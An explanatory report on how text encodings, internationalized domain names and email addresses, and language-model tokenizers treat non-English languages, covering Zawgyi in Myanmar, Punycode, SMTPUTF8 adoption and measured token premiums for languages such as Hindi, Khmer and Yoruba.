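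A converter like this could have prolonged the use of Zawgyi by removing the inconvenience of keeping it. But in Myanmar it coincided with a legal deadline, and Facebook had already stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users. The company said it would keep converting text until most people had moved to Unicode. It turned the converter off in mid-2025, according to a petition update by Saw Aung Myin (2025). That is thin evidence, but it suggests the transition was largely over.

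Old Zawgyi text remained after the switch, and some of it ends up in the data that trains language models. *MADLAD-400* (2023), a multilingual collection of web text, found that a large fraction of its Burmese-script text was in Zawgyi, and converted each document that a detector rated more likely than not to be Zawgyi. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which introduces a test of language understanding in Burmese, warns that Zawgyi text may still appear in raw datasets. The 99% figure for UTF-8 doesn't measure how much is left, because Zawgyi uses Unicode's numbers and a website can store it as UTF-8 like any other text.

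It is uncertain how much harm the leftovers do. The best comparison comes from Limbum, a language of Cameroon with an old font encoding in which tone marks appear as stray letters. In *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language* (2026), translation models trained on properly encoded Limbum scored only 0.7 points higher than models trained on the old encoding, and they were no better at tones. The old encoding caused a bigger problem in measurement, inflating a model's score by 2.2 points because each stray letter counted as an extra match. If Burmese is similar, leftover Zawgyi is mainly a nuisance for people who clean data and test models, although one small language is limited evidence.

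### "ASCII imperialism" and the Chinese keyboard

In 2009, Daniel Pargman and Jacob Palme published a book chapter called "ASCII imperialism". The phrase seems to be older. James (2015), writing to a mailing list for historians of computing, traced it to a 1999 text that credits the Finnish library activist Mikael Böök, whose name is hard to search for because ASCII has no "ö". James described the chapter as "more a survey of concerns than a historical study". The phrase is partly fair as a description of ASCII's early decades, because an American committee designed the code for English, and Swedes then had to choose between Swedish letters and curly braces.

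People can type even Chinese, which has tens of thousands of characters and no alphabet, on a standard keyboard with a few dozen keys. Mullaney (2024), in *The Chinese Computer*, describes how engineers made this possible with a form of writing he calls "hypography". The typist enters a short code, and software called an input method uses it to retrieve the characters. Language Log's *The Chinese Computer* repeats one of his examples, in which typing "zhrmghg" brings up 中华人民共和国, the full name of the People's Republic of China. That takes seven keystrokes, whereas the name has 23 letters when written in Latin script as "Zhonghua renmin gongheguo", and the English name takes 30 keystrokes with its spaces. Official names suit this method especially well, and less predictable text will often need more typing. Still, the example shows that a keyboard designed for English doesn't have to make Chinese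 slower to write.

Mullaney acknowledges the original bias. In *John Cayley reviews The Chinese Computer*, Cayley notes that Mullaney writes of a "foundational provincialism" in English-language computing to bring out the ingenuity of the engineers who had to work around it. His disagreement with Pargman and Palme's title is mainly about what happened next. In his account, the early handicap led to an invention that removed most of it.

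This may not generalise far. An input method is a converter, and Chinese engineers and users paid for it, much as the newcomers do in Choi's model. They could afford to because there were so many of them. Burmese developers worked under international sanctions in a small market, and their workaround, Zawgyi, created a new problem that took more than a decade to solve. It also left out the Shan and the Mon, who were even fewer in number. A workaround is much more likely to succeed when a large country needs it. The Chinese script also had the unplanned advantage that each character carries enough meaning to keep text short, even at three bytes per character.

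### Applying the four tests

ASCII's gaps in coverage did not become locked in. A feasible alternative existed from the early 1990s, and UTF-8 made switching so easy for existing ASCII users that even a small gain justified it. ASCII is no longer an obstacle for other scripts, though some still lack good fonts and keyboards and a few are not yet in Unicode.

Zawgyi was locked in for about eight years from 2011, when a better system became available on ordinary computers. Its popularity reinforced itself, and anyone who switched alone would have lost more than they gained, even though the country as a whole stood to benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis could object that the effort and expense of moving everyone together must count too. The government was able to bear them, and the move went ahead. It is hard to say whether the benefits outweighed the total effort and expense, since nobody seems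 to have added up either side. The case shows that this kind of lock-in can end when someone has the authority to set a single date for everybody to switch.

The difference in how many bytes UTF-8 needs for different languages has proved far more durable, but on the web it probably isn't harmful lock-in. Alternatives do exist. UTF-16, for example, stores a Burmese letter in two bytes, though it also needs two for an English one. UTF-8 is also self-reinforcing, because every new program is built to use it. But the benefit of leaving it is too small. Replacing it would mean changing browsers, servers and a huge number of files, and van der Goot's most thoroughly tested alternative saves about a tenth of the space. The effort of switching almost certainly outweighs the combined benefit to everyone, so keeping UTF-8 is a reasonable trade-off. Text messages are a more likely example of harmful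 lock-in, since the national language tables offered a large benefit to users but little or none to the operators and manufacturers who would have had to adopt them.

Compatibility with ASCII matters little inside a language model, because a developer can convert text to any encoding before training and convert the model's output back to UTF-8, without anyone else having to do the same. Yet as far as van der Goot could establish, every text model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, uses UTF-8.

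Moving away from UTF-8 would help some languages more than others. Jang and colleagues trained small models that read encoded text directly and found that shorter encodings made the models better at predicting Chinese and Korean. For Tamil and Georgian, the choice of encoding made no significant difference, even when one version of a text was seven or eight times as long as another, though a shorter encoding would still save computation. Most models, however, use byte-pair encoding, which can do much of this shortening itself by merging the three bytes of a common Burmese letter into one token, if the tokenizer's training sample contains enough Burmese.

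## How domain names were opened to other scripts

Domain names, such as the example.org in a web or email address, were limited to ASCII for years after web pages could show Chinese. They took longer to change because a name has to lead every computer on the internet to the same place, while a page only has to work for its readers. Engineers eventually added a converter that turns names in other scripts into ASCII, and left the old system as it was. The converter works well, but only about 1% of registered names need it.

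### Letters, digits and hyphens

The Domain Name System (DNS), introduced in 1983, translates names into the numeric addresses of computers. The parts of a name between the dots are called labels. A host name's labels may contain only the letters a to z, the digits 0 to 9 and the hyphen. Capitals are treated as lowercase, so there are 37 distinct characters.

The protocol itself has no such limit. A 1997 clarification of the DNS standard confirms that a label can be any string of up to 63 bytes. The narrower rule began as advice in the 1987 standard, because mail and remote-login programs might fail on names in any other form. Developers then wrote more software that relied on the advice, and it became a requirement.

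In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to open domain names to other scripts. *Internationalizing the Domain Name System* (Huston) describes the group's two options. Either the DNS and everything that handled its names would have to accept Unicode text, or applications would translate that text into the 37 permitted characters before passing it on. The first option was risky because ASCII needs only seven of the eight bits in a byte, and some programs did not preserve the eighth, so a Japanese name sent as UTF-8 might have been corrupted. One such program anywhere between user and server was enough to make a name fail, and nobody knew where they all were or could make their owners replace them. Separate directories for different scripts would have avoided the problem, but the same name could then have led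 to different places.

The group chose translation because it assumed that upgrading applications was easier than upgrading the DNS. Huston leaves open whether this was an elegant solution or just moved the problem elsewhere. But translation did let people upgrade one at a time. Anyone with a new browser could use a Japanese name straight away, while those with older ones could still type the translated form.

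### How Punycode translates a name

The translation method is called Punycode. To translate the German name München (Munich), a browser first changes the "M" to lowercase. It then copies the ASCII letters, "mnchen", and adds a hyphen and a code for the missing "ü". The prefix "xn--" marks the result as a translation, so the DNS stores xn--mnchen-3ya.

The code "3ya" stands for the number 869. Punycode uses a to z as the digits 0 to 25 and 0 to 9 as the digits 26 to 35, so 3, y and a mean 29, 24 and 0. In this example the first digit counts ones, the second counts 35s and the third counts 1,225s:

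29 × 1 + 24 × 35 + 0 × 1,225 = 869.

That number, 869, gives both the missing letter and its position. "mnchen" has six letters, so there are seven places where another could go. Dividing 869 by 7 gives 124, remainder 1. Punycode counts from 128, the first number after ASCII, so the letter's Unicode number is 128 + 124 = 252, which is "ü". The remainder of 1 means that one letter comes before the "ü".

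| What the user sees | What the server sees | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 | Bytes as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| münchen | xn--mnchen-3ya | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| рф (Russian Federation) | xn--p1ai | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 記念 (commemoration) | xn--h7tw15g | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| परीक्षा (Hindi for "test") | xn--11b5bs3a9aj6g | 7 | 21 | 17 |

Translation into Punycode makes every name longer than an English one with the same number of characters, and the 63-byte limit still applies, so a long Hindi phrase may not fit. But the Hindi word is shorter in Punycode than in UTF-8. Punycode inserts the missing characters in the order of their Unicode numbers and records only the distance from each to the next, which is small within one script. Putting UTF-8 directly into the DNS would therefore have left Hindi speakers with less room than Punycode does, although German speakers would have had more.

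### What can go wrong at the edges

The DNS looks for exact matches, so every application has to translate a name in the same way. The IETF's 2003 rules turned the German "ß" into "ss", so faß.de led to fass.de. The revised rules treat "ß" as a letter of its own, so faß.de becomes xn--fa-hia.de. During the changeover, two browsers could open different websites for the same typed name.

Display was a bigger nuisance at first. Some browsers treated a typed name in another script as a search query, and others showed only the translated form. UASG's *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (2025) gives the example of a Lao address that turned into a string beginning "xn-----k1ib5a8a0c". UASG, a volunteer group that campaigned for software to accept all valid names, reports that every major browser now displays and opens these names correctly. That may well be right, but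 according to CircleID's *ICANN Sets Guidelines to Advance Universal Acceptance of Internationalized Domains and Email* (2026), ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, has no browser tests newer than 2022 in its inventory.

Lookalike characters are harder to deal with. The Latin "a" is number 97 in Unicode and the Cyrillic "а" is number 1072, but they look the same in most fonts. In 2017 the developer Xudong Zheng registered an all-Cyrillic domain name that looked almost identical to apple.com in Chrome and Firefox. Browsers guard against this by showing the "xn--" form of names they flag as suspicious. This protects people who read Latin script, but it can occasionally make a legitimate Cyrillic name unreadable.

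The danger from lookalike names seems smaller than its reputation. ICANN (2026) analysed lists of names reported for phishing, malware and botnets between October 2023 and September 2025. The lists included 0.47% of ASCII names but only 0.09% of names in other scripts or with accented letters. They included 0.26% of accented Latin names, which are well suited to imitating ordinary ones, and 0.04% of Chinese names. These figures may understate the problem, because a lookalike that nobody noticed would not be listed, but they give no reason to treat names in other scripts as unusually suspect.

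### From the first standard to whole addresses

The IETF published its first standard for internationalized domain names (IDNs) in 2003. It was tied to one version of Unicode. IDNA2008, a revision whose final text appeared in 2010, removed that dependence. At first only the part before the last dot could be in another script, so a Russian typing a Cyrillic name still had to switch keyboards to add ".ru" or ".com".

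ICANN began accepting requests for country endings in local scripts in 2009. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates received Arabic ones on 5 May 2010, and Russia's .рф followed a week later. UNESCO's *Advancing Universal Acceptance of All Domain Names and Email Addresses* (2026), a policy brief written by ICANN, counts 151 local-script endings today, in 37 languages and 23 scripts. Of these, 61 belong to countries and territories.

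The choice of these country endings is still restricted by their resemblance to existing ones. In October 2026 ICANN's board adopted permanent rules for them but rejected a proposed special review for those that resemble an existing ending only in capital letters. The board said such applicants could ask for a different ending, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN beschließt Regeln für internationalisierte Länderendungen und lehnt eine Prüfstufe ab*.

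### Why email was harder

A browser can translate a domain name because the rules are public and the same for everyone. The part of an email address before the @ sign has no such rules. Only the server that holds the mailbox may interpret it, so no other machine can safely rewrite it. An address such as иван@пример.рф must therefore be sent unchanged, in UTF-8, and the sender's mail program, the recipient's server and every server in between must be able to handle it.

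Under the IETF's 2012 standard, each mail server announces whether it supports an extension called SMTPUTF8. If the next server on the route does not support it, the message fails. An experimental predecessor let senders supply a backup ASCII address for older routes, but the IETF left this feature out of the final version.

The results differ much as one would expect.

| What the software has to do | Earlier result | Newest result |
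|---|---|---|
| Major browsers: open and display a name in another script | limited support around 2015 | all of them (2025) |
| Mail servers: handle an address in another script | 19.5% of domains (2021) | 29.2% of domains (2026) |
| Popular websites: accept an address wholly in another script | 8% (2017) | 14% (2025) |

The website figures come from UASG and the mail figures from CircleID's account of ICANN's surveys. ICANN's *Universal Acceptance Readiness Evaluations* explains that the mail percentage counts domains with a mail server under generic endings such as .com. One large provider can therefore change it considerably. Gmail and Outlook both exchange mail with these addresses, so the share of people who could receive a message from иван@пример.рф is probably well above 29%.

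Ivan would have more trouble opening accounts with it. A 2019 draft report posted to an ICANN mailing list found that half the websites tested accepted an ASCII mailbox at a domain in another script, which can be converted to ASCII, but only 13% accepted a mailbox in another script at an ASCII domain. The draft attributed much of the problem to the standard HTML5 email field, which many websites use in their forms and which did not accept mailboxes in other scripts. Some failures are unrelated to script. In 2025 about a tenth of websites still rejected ASCII addresses with newer endings longer than three letters, according to UASG, presumably because their developers had assumed that endings were short.

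### How many names there are

By June 2026 people had registered about 4.3 million internationalized names, according to CircleID's *ICANN Reports Persistent Acceptance Gaps for Internationalized Domains*. That is about 1.1% of all domain names, based on the total in Internet Society NGO's *Domain name market surpasses 401 million registrations*. The number has probably fallen since December 2017, when there were 7.5 million, or 2% of all names, according to an industry report summarised by Business Wire (2018). The two counts may not cover the same domains, but EURid's *IDN Market Report 2026 Highlights Ongoing Challenges for Multilingual Internet Adoption* (2026) also describes a market that is still shrinking, though more slowly.

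Russia is the main success. Its .рф domain is the largest country domain of its kind, with 800,941 names on 27 April 2026, according to the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *The .РФ domain exceeds 800,000 registrations* (2026). But .рф already had almost 700,000 names within a month of open registration in November 2010, and it grew by only about 15% over the next fifteen years. The older .ru had 6,119,675 names in April 2026, according to the Center's *Happy birthday, .RU!* (2026), between seven and eight times as many as .рф.

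At the end of 2025, China's .cn domain had 20,768,082 names and .中国 ("China") had 159,480, a ratio of about 130 to one, according to official Chinese figures reported in Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *China’s ccTLDs dip slightly* (2026). This ratio overstates the preference for Latin letters, because some .cn names are written in Chinese characters before the dot.

### Software or habit?

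One explanation for these low numbers is that the software still isn't good enough. Many people want a domain mainly for email, and 18.5% of .ru names with an active service are used for nothing else. A Cyrillic name is worth less to these buyers if the matching mailbox can't receive every message or be used to open an account at most websites. The Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ's *Internationalized email addresses support study published* (2026) found that only 40,285 .рф names, or 5% of the total, had a working mail server that supported SMTPUTF8 in April 2026, although many of the others may have no mail service.

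But registrations fell as software improved, which suggests that software was not the main obstacle. The contrast between Russia and China is also hard to explain by software. Names in .рф and .中国 depend on the same standards and much of the same software, but .рф is 13% of the size of .ru, while .中国 is less than 1% of the size of .cn.

The other explanation is that people got used to Latin domain names while no other script worked. EURid lists habit and familiarity among the reasons users keep choosing them. When .рф opened to everyone, .ru was already sixteen years old, and Russian businesses had printed .ru addresses on their signs and taught their customers to type them.

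Existing owners' reluctance to move only partly explains why .рф is so much smaller than .ru. In 2025 people registered 207,654 new names in .рф, against about 1.84 million in .ru over roughly the same twelve months. That is 11%, slightly less than .рф's overall size relative to .ru. New buyers, many of whom have no old address to protect, choose Cyrillic no more often than the existing totals would suggest. They may be choosing .ru because their customers are used to it and expect it.

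Or they may prefer Latin names. A Latin address is easier to type abroad, and people type fewer addresses of any kind now that they have search engines and phone apps. Chinese companies can also use digits, which were always allowed. China's railways sell tickets at 12306.cn, which is as easy to remember in Chinese as in English. Registration figures can't show whether people choose Latin names out of habit from the ASCII years or would have preferred them anyway.

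Recent registrations in Russia show that demand for Cyrillic domain names can rise without any change in the software. A law on the use of Russian took effect on 1 March 2026, and businesses began converting their brand names into Cyrillic. Registrations in .рф rose by 2.8% in less than four months, compared with 2.5% in the whole of 2025. The registry's director attributes the rise to several causes, including the law and the recent addition of letters for other languages of Russia. The increase is about 22,000 names, so it modestly supports the second explanation.

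Investors seem to doubt that demand exists for domain endings in other scripts. ICANN's previous application round for new generic endings, in 2012, led to more than 1,200, of which 90 were in other scripts. CircleID's *Low IDN Applications Raise Concerns for ICANN’s 2026 New gTLD Round* gives a preliminary count of only 21 applications for internationalized endings in the 2026 round, about 1.3% of the total. Applicants pay to enter and hope to earn the money back from registrations, so the low number is a reasonable indication of what the industry expects.

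On this evidence, low demand explains the low use of web names better than poor software support does. For email, poor software support is still a serious obstacle, and its effect is hard to separate from that of low demand. UNESCO describes a cycle in which people don't ask for addresses in their own script because few systems accept them, and companies don't add support because nobody asks.

### Applying the four tests

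A feasible alternative to ASCII-only web names has existed since 2003, and one for complete addresses since 2010. The old restriction does little to reinforce itself, because a Cyrillic name works in a modern browser whatever names other people use. The ASCII-only core of the DNS will probably stay for good, but keeping it is a reasonable trade-off because replacing it would cost an enormous amount and give users almost no visible benefit. The remaining effects are longer stored names, an occasional "xn--" in the address bar, and any habits left over from the ASCII-only years.

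Email comes closer to lock-in, because the technology for addresses in other scripts works, but low demand and low support reinforce each other. Enabling SMTPUTF8, the extension that allows these addresses, may cost a mail provider little, but the provider gains even less if hardly any of its customers write to them. A provider whose customers use such addresses does have a reason to support the extension. The Russian host Reg.ru, for example, runs the mail for 80% of the .рф names that support it. It is unclear whether the total benefit exceeds the total cost, because nobody knows how many people would want these addresses if they worked everywhere.

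Support is also still rising, which suggests a very long delay more than a permanent block. If mail servers keep improving by two percentage points a year, they will need more than 35 years to reach 100%. Websites would need over a century at their 2017 to 2025 pace. Adoption seldom follows a straight line, and correcting one widely used form field could help thousands of websites at once. But no authority can set a date for the whole internet to switch, the way Myanmar's government did for the country's fonts.

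With text encoding, removing the technical restriction was nearly enough to bring other scripts into use. Programmers and software companies switched to UTF-8, mostly without readers noticing. But people choose, advertise and remember domain names, so each owner had to decide to use another script. By the time owners had that option, most had learned to manage without it.

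## Why the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages

Byte-pair encoding could remove most of the length differences that UTF-8 leaves between languages, but in practice it does this thoroughly for some languages and hardly at all for others. This is mainly because of the mix of languages in the text developers use to train the tokenizer. However, even tokenizers that treat every language alike need more tokens for some languages than for others.

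### Nine greetings in English and one in Hindi

Suppose a developer builds a tokenizer from a sample of ten words: "hello" nine times and the Hindi greeting नमस्ते ("namaste") once. "hello" starts as five bytes, one per letter. The Hindi word starts as 18 bytes because it has six Unicode characters, four consonants and two marks, and each takes three bytes. When several adjacent pairs are equally common, the program that builds the tokenizer merges the one that comes first.

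| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | Tokens in "hello" | Tokens in नमस्ते |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 5 | 18 |
| 1 | h + e | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | he + l | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | hel + l | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | hell + o | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 224 + 164 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 6 | 224 + 165 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

After four merges, "hello" is a single token and the Hindi word is still 18 separate bytes. The most common Hindi pair, 224 and 164, begins four of the word's six characters, but each pair merged in "hello" occurs nine times. A developer who wanted only four merges would stop here, while a larger vocabulary would give Hindi the fifth and sixth merges. Every remaining pair then occurs only once, and नमस्ते needs eleven more merges to become one token, which brings the total to 17, including the four for "hello".

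If each word instead occurs five times, the pair 224 and 164 occurs 20 times and every pair in "hello" only five, so the first merge combines bytes in the Hindi word. The second merge does too. All the remaining pairs are then tied at five, so the next two merges depend on how the program breaks ties. After four merges, the Hindi word is between two and four times as long as "hello", compared with 18 times as long with the English-heavy sample.

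Even with equal counts, नमस्ते is harder to compress than "hello". Turning "hello" into one token takes four merges whatever the sample, and नमस्ते takes 13. This matters less than it seems in a real vocabulary, because the merge of bytes 224 and 164 helps compress nearly every Hindi word.

### Measuring the premium

If N_T(L) is the number of tokens that tokenizer T needs for a text in language L, the token premium of that language is

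P_T(L) = N_T(L) ÷ N_T(English),

where both counts are for the same content. On the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 used in 2023, "Have a great day!" takes five tokens, "Tenha um ótimo dia!" in Portuguese takes eight and "Vi auguro una buona giornata!" in Italian takes nine. The premiums for this sentence are 1.6 and 1.8.

One sentence is too small a sample, so Petrov and colleagues (2023) used FLORES-200, a set of 2,000 sentences with human translations into 200 languages. Their results are the usual baseline. On the same tokenizer, premiums ran from about 1.5 for Portuguese to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One of the Shan words for "you", a consonant and three marks totalling 12 bytes, took nine tokens. The tokenizer had joined only the first two bytes in each of three of these characters, which is roughly the state of the Hindi word after the fifth merge above.

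A very low premium can be a measurement error. Some tokenizers replace characters they lack with a single "unknown" marker, which discards text and makes the token count misleadingly low. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, report a premium of only 0.29 for Chinese on the tokenizer of Google's T5, and suppose that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But their breakdown of that vocabulary lists just ten three-byte characters, and nearly every Chinese character takes three bytes, so lost text is the more likely explanation.

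### How premiums stand now

Three papers from 2026 provide newer measurements, each on a different kind of text. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used nearly 2,000 English news sentences and their professional translations, and counted tokens with the tokenizers of seven model families widely used in 2026. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python programs.

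In the table, "OpenAI 2023" is the vocabulary of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and "OpenAI 2024" is the one that GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models use. The last two columns give the lowest and highest premiums that Serval found for each language.

| Language | OpenAI 2023, Câmara | OpenAI 2024, Câmara | OpenAI 2024, Roy and colleagues | OpenAI 2024, Serval | Lowest, Serval | Highest, Serval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
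| Chinese | 1.70 | 1.13 | – | 1.26 | 0.95 (DeepSeek) | 1.40 (Mistral) |
| French | 1.58 | 1.32 | – | 1.36 | 1.31 (Mistral) | 1.58 (Llama 3) |
| Arabic | 2.72 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.30 (Mistral) | 1.73 (Llama 3) |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | – | – | – | – |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.34 (Gemma 3) | 4.56 (Qwen3) |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 | 1.56 | – | – | – |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 2.09 | – | – | – |
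| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 2.37 | – | – | – |
| Khmer | – | – | – | 3.24 | 2.43 (Gemma 3) | 14.32 (Mistral) |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | – | – | – | – |

Câmara and Serval both stand to gain commercially if existing tokenizers look inefficient. Câmara founded LUA Vision, a São Paulo company that develops language models. Serval works at Baracoda AI Labs as well as at a business school, and Serval's paper presents a tokenizer for French that Baracoda built. Roy and colleagues work at universities in New York and Texas. Most of the tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat those counts.

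The results for OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary mostly agree, given how different the texts are. Roy and colleagues probably understate the premium for ordinary prose, because they left Python terms such as "TypeError" in English. When they kept only items that were at least 75% Bengali script, the average premiums for each text length rose from 1.50–1.65 to 1.79–2.11. They also relied on machine translation for Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba.

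Câmara's figures for Vietnamese are unreliable, so the table leaves the language out. He gives premiums of 4.45 and 3.56 on OpenAI's two vocabularies. On FLORES-200, Churchill and Skiena found 2.47 and 1.50, and Petrov and colleagues found 2.45 for the older one. A clumsy translation can't explain the difference, because it would have raised the premium on every tokenizer, and Câmara's own figure for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is an ordinary 1.47. The Vietnamese file may store its accents as separate characters, which some tokenizers recombine before they split the text. For Hindi, Bengali and Amharic, Churchill and Skiena found premiums of 1.59, 1.72 and 5.91 on the 2024 vocabulary, much the same pattern as Câmara's.

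### Falling, but unevenly

With OpenAI's 2023 vocabulary, Hindi needed 4.41 extra tokens for every English token. With the 2024 vocabulary it needed 0.53, a drop of 88%. The excess fell nearly as much for Bengali and Tamil, but only 36% for Amharic, which still needs almost seven times as many tokens as English. Shan started even further behind. Churchill and Skiena report that it needs 19 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokenizer, 15 times as many with the 2023 vocabulary and 8 times as many with the 2024 one.

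These premiums fell because text in other languages now takes fewer tokens, while English takes almost as many as before. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across 100 languages, found that the average Hindi token covers 1.7 bytes with GPT-2's tokenizer and 9.3 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. A Hindi letter takes three bytes, so GPT-2 uses nearly two tokens per letter, while Gemma 3 fits about three letters into each token. The average English token grew by less than 10%.

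The choice of tokenizer now matters more than its age for some languages. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, has a premium of 2.43 on Gemma 3 and 14.32 on Mistral's current tokenizer, which is nearly as high as Shan's was in 2023. Hindi needs about a third more tokens than English on Gemma 3, but more than four times as many on Qwen3. Roy and colleagues found that Bengali's premium was 1.56 on OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary and about 4.5 on those of two older open models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B. Users of other models therefore can't assume that their tokenizers have improved as much as OpenAI's.

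Even French, which has plenty of text and shares an alphabet with English, needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English. On Serval's news sentences, French was still among the 24 of 124 languages and language varieties that needed the fewest tokens on every tokenizer. The median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer.

The premium is a ratio to the English token count, so a tokenizer can also lower it by splitting English into more tokens. Anthropic's tokenizer for its fifth generation of Claude models has a middling French premium of 1.45, but it needs about 84,000 tokens for Serval's English sentences, while the others need 52,000 to 54,000. The same effect may also explain Câmara's most surprising result. The Brazilian model Tucano, whose vocabulary was built from Portuguese, had the lowest premium for 11 of 13 languages of the Global South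 that use the Latin alphabet, including Guarani and Quechua. Câmara concludes that Tucano is cheaper for these languages. But Portuguese itself has a premium of only 0.64 on Tucano, which implies that English takes unusually many tokens there. The low premium for Guarani may come largely from this high English count, and Guarani could even need more tokens on Tucano than on other models.

### How the vocabulary is shared

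The differences between tokenizers are the best evidence that the vocabulary's make-up is the main cause of the largest premiums. Both of Serval's counts use the same Khmer sentences and the same UTF-8 encoding, so neither the sentences nor the encoding can explain why one tokenizer needs six times as many tokens as the other relative to English.

Churchill and Skiena counted how many different three-byte characters, such as those of Hindi, Amharic and Chinese, appear in OpenAI's vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary has 195, the 2023 vocabulary has 1,056 and the 2024 vocabulary has 4,561. A character missing from the vocabulary takes at least two tokens, and often three, every time it occurs.

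The kind of text in the sample matters as well as the amount. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-2's tokenizer had a single token for ゼウス, the Japanese name for Zeus, but used three for 言, the much more common character for "to say". The sample evidently contained some Japanese, but it was unrepresentative of the language.

A tokenizer can serve several Indian languages well if its developer aims for that. Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 1.01 for Bengali, 1.06 for Tamil and 1.16 for Hindi on the tokenizer for MuRIL, a model for 16 Indian languages and English. A high English count may make these premiums look slightly lower, as with Tucano. But premiums this low were achievable in 2023, when OpenAI's vocabulary needed more than five times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, so neither the Hindi language nor its script made such a large premium unavoidable.

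### When every language has its own tokenizer

Unequal shares of the vocabulary explain only part of the difference. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed that cause by training about 7,000 tokenizers across 97 languages, each on a single language. In the main comparison, every tokenizer had the same amount of text (300 megabytes), vocabulary size and training method. The number of tokens needed for the FLORES-200 sentences still varied widely between languages, and English was among those that needed the fewest.

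For seven of the languages that did worst, the researchers trained new tokenizers on sentences with the same content as an English sample. This reduced the token counts by only about 1%, so poor or unrepresentative training text was not the reason for the high counts.

#### Bytes per character

Arnett and colleagues found a very slight tendency for languages with longer UTF-8 encodings to need fewer tokens. They had expected the opposite, because BPE has more merging to do when text takes up more bytes. Languages in the Latin alphabet needed significantly more tokens than those in Cyrillic or in most other scripts.

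This is consistent with the calculation in the Hindi example. Only about 130 merges, in a vocabulary of 50,000, are enough to make every character in Tamil's block of 128 a single token. A tokenizer dedicated to a language with a small alphabet can therefore soon offset the script's longer encoding.

Byte length matters much more when a language has very little of the vocabulary, because a text can take at most as many tokens as it has bytes. Shan text is 3.94 times as long as English in bytes. If the tokenizer has learned few merges for Shan, its token count stays near its byte count, while English takes a quarter as many tokens as bytes, or fewer. A small vocabulary share therefore raises token counts more for scripts that need more bytes in UTF-8, but UTF-8 does not by itself force any script to use many more tokens than English.

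#### The length of the text

Some languages need more letters to express the same content. Serval splits the premium into two factors:

premium = (characters in L ÷ characters in English) × (tokens per character in L ÷ tokens per character in English).

The French translations have 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, so they would need 18% more tokens even if both languages were cut into pieces of the same length. Mistral's tokenizer also uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character in French, which gives a premium of 1.18 × 1.11 = 1.31. Llama 3's tokenizer uses 1.33 times as many per character, which raises the premium to about 1.58.

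Part of that 18% may come from translation. Arnett and colleagues warn that FLORES-200, which also consists of translations from English, may be distorted in the same way. Câmara ran two Portuguese translations of the Declaration through the same tokenizer and got premiums of 1.22 and 1.15, so small differences in any of these figures mean little.

Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, yet its premium is between 2.11 and 2.21 on all six international tokenizers he tested. Because the premium hardly changes between tokenizers, it probably reflects the length of the text. The Pidgin version of the Declaration may be much longer than the English one.

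#### Splitting at spaces

Most tokenizers first split a text at its spaces and let BPE merge bytes only within the resulting pieces, so even a perfect vocabulary needs at least one token per word. One FLORES-200 sentence, about a printable medical chip, has 44 words in Scottish Gaelic, 43 in English and 28 in Finnish, which uses one long word where English uses several. The minimum for this sentence is therefore 44 tokens in Gaelic and 28 in Finnish.

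The proportion of spaces explained about 9% of the variation in token counts between languages when the vocabulary had 33,000 entries, and 25% when it had 262,000. This is probably because a large vocabulary already has single tokens for most common words, and the ban on merging across spaces stops it from compressing the text further.

Lifting the ban let tokenizers merge whole phrases, such as "of the", which reduced the average number of tokens. It also narrowed the gaps between languages, although this effect was no longer statistically clear with vocabularies of 131,000 entries or more. Enlarging the vocabulary alone reduced token counts but did not narrow the gaps. Choosing a different vocabulary size for each language did narrow them, but for some groups of languages, such as Telugu, Khmer and German, no choice of sizes gave equal counts.

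Some splitting rules also cut at other symbols. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that common rules break up written syllables in Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala because they treat vowel signs like punctuation. A rule that cut at every mark would divide नमस्ते into four pieces before any merging began, and those pieces could never become one token, however much Hindi the sample contained. Tahitian has a similar problem with its glottal stop, which people often type as an apostrophe.

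A developer who started afresh and treated all languages equally would therefore still not bring every premium down to 1, because the same sentence would still be longer in some languages than in others. But splitting text at spaces and symbols is a design decision, and it became the default in tokenizers whose designers were thinking mainly of English. So the controlled results do not show that the remaining differences come entirely from the languages themselves.

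### Why Yoruba costs so much in Latin letters

Yoruba, spoken by more than 40 million people, mostly in Nigeria, uses the Latin alphabet. Yet on OpenAI's 2024 vocabulary, it has the highest premium of the five languages Roy and colleagues tested, at 2.37, and Câmara's figure is 3.14. Swahili, which uses the same alphabet without accents, has a premium of 1.42.

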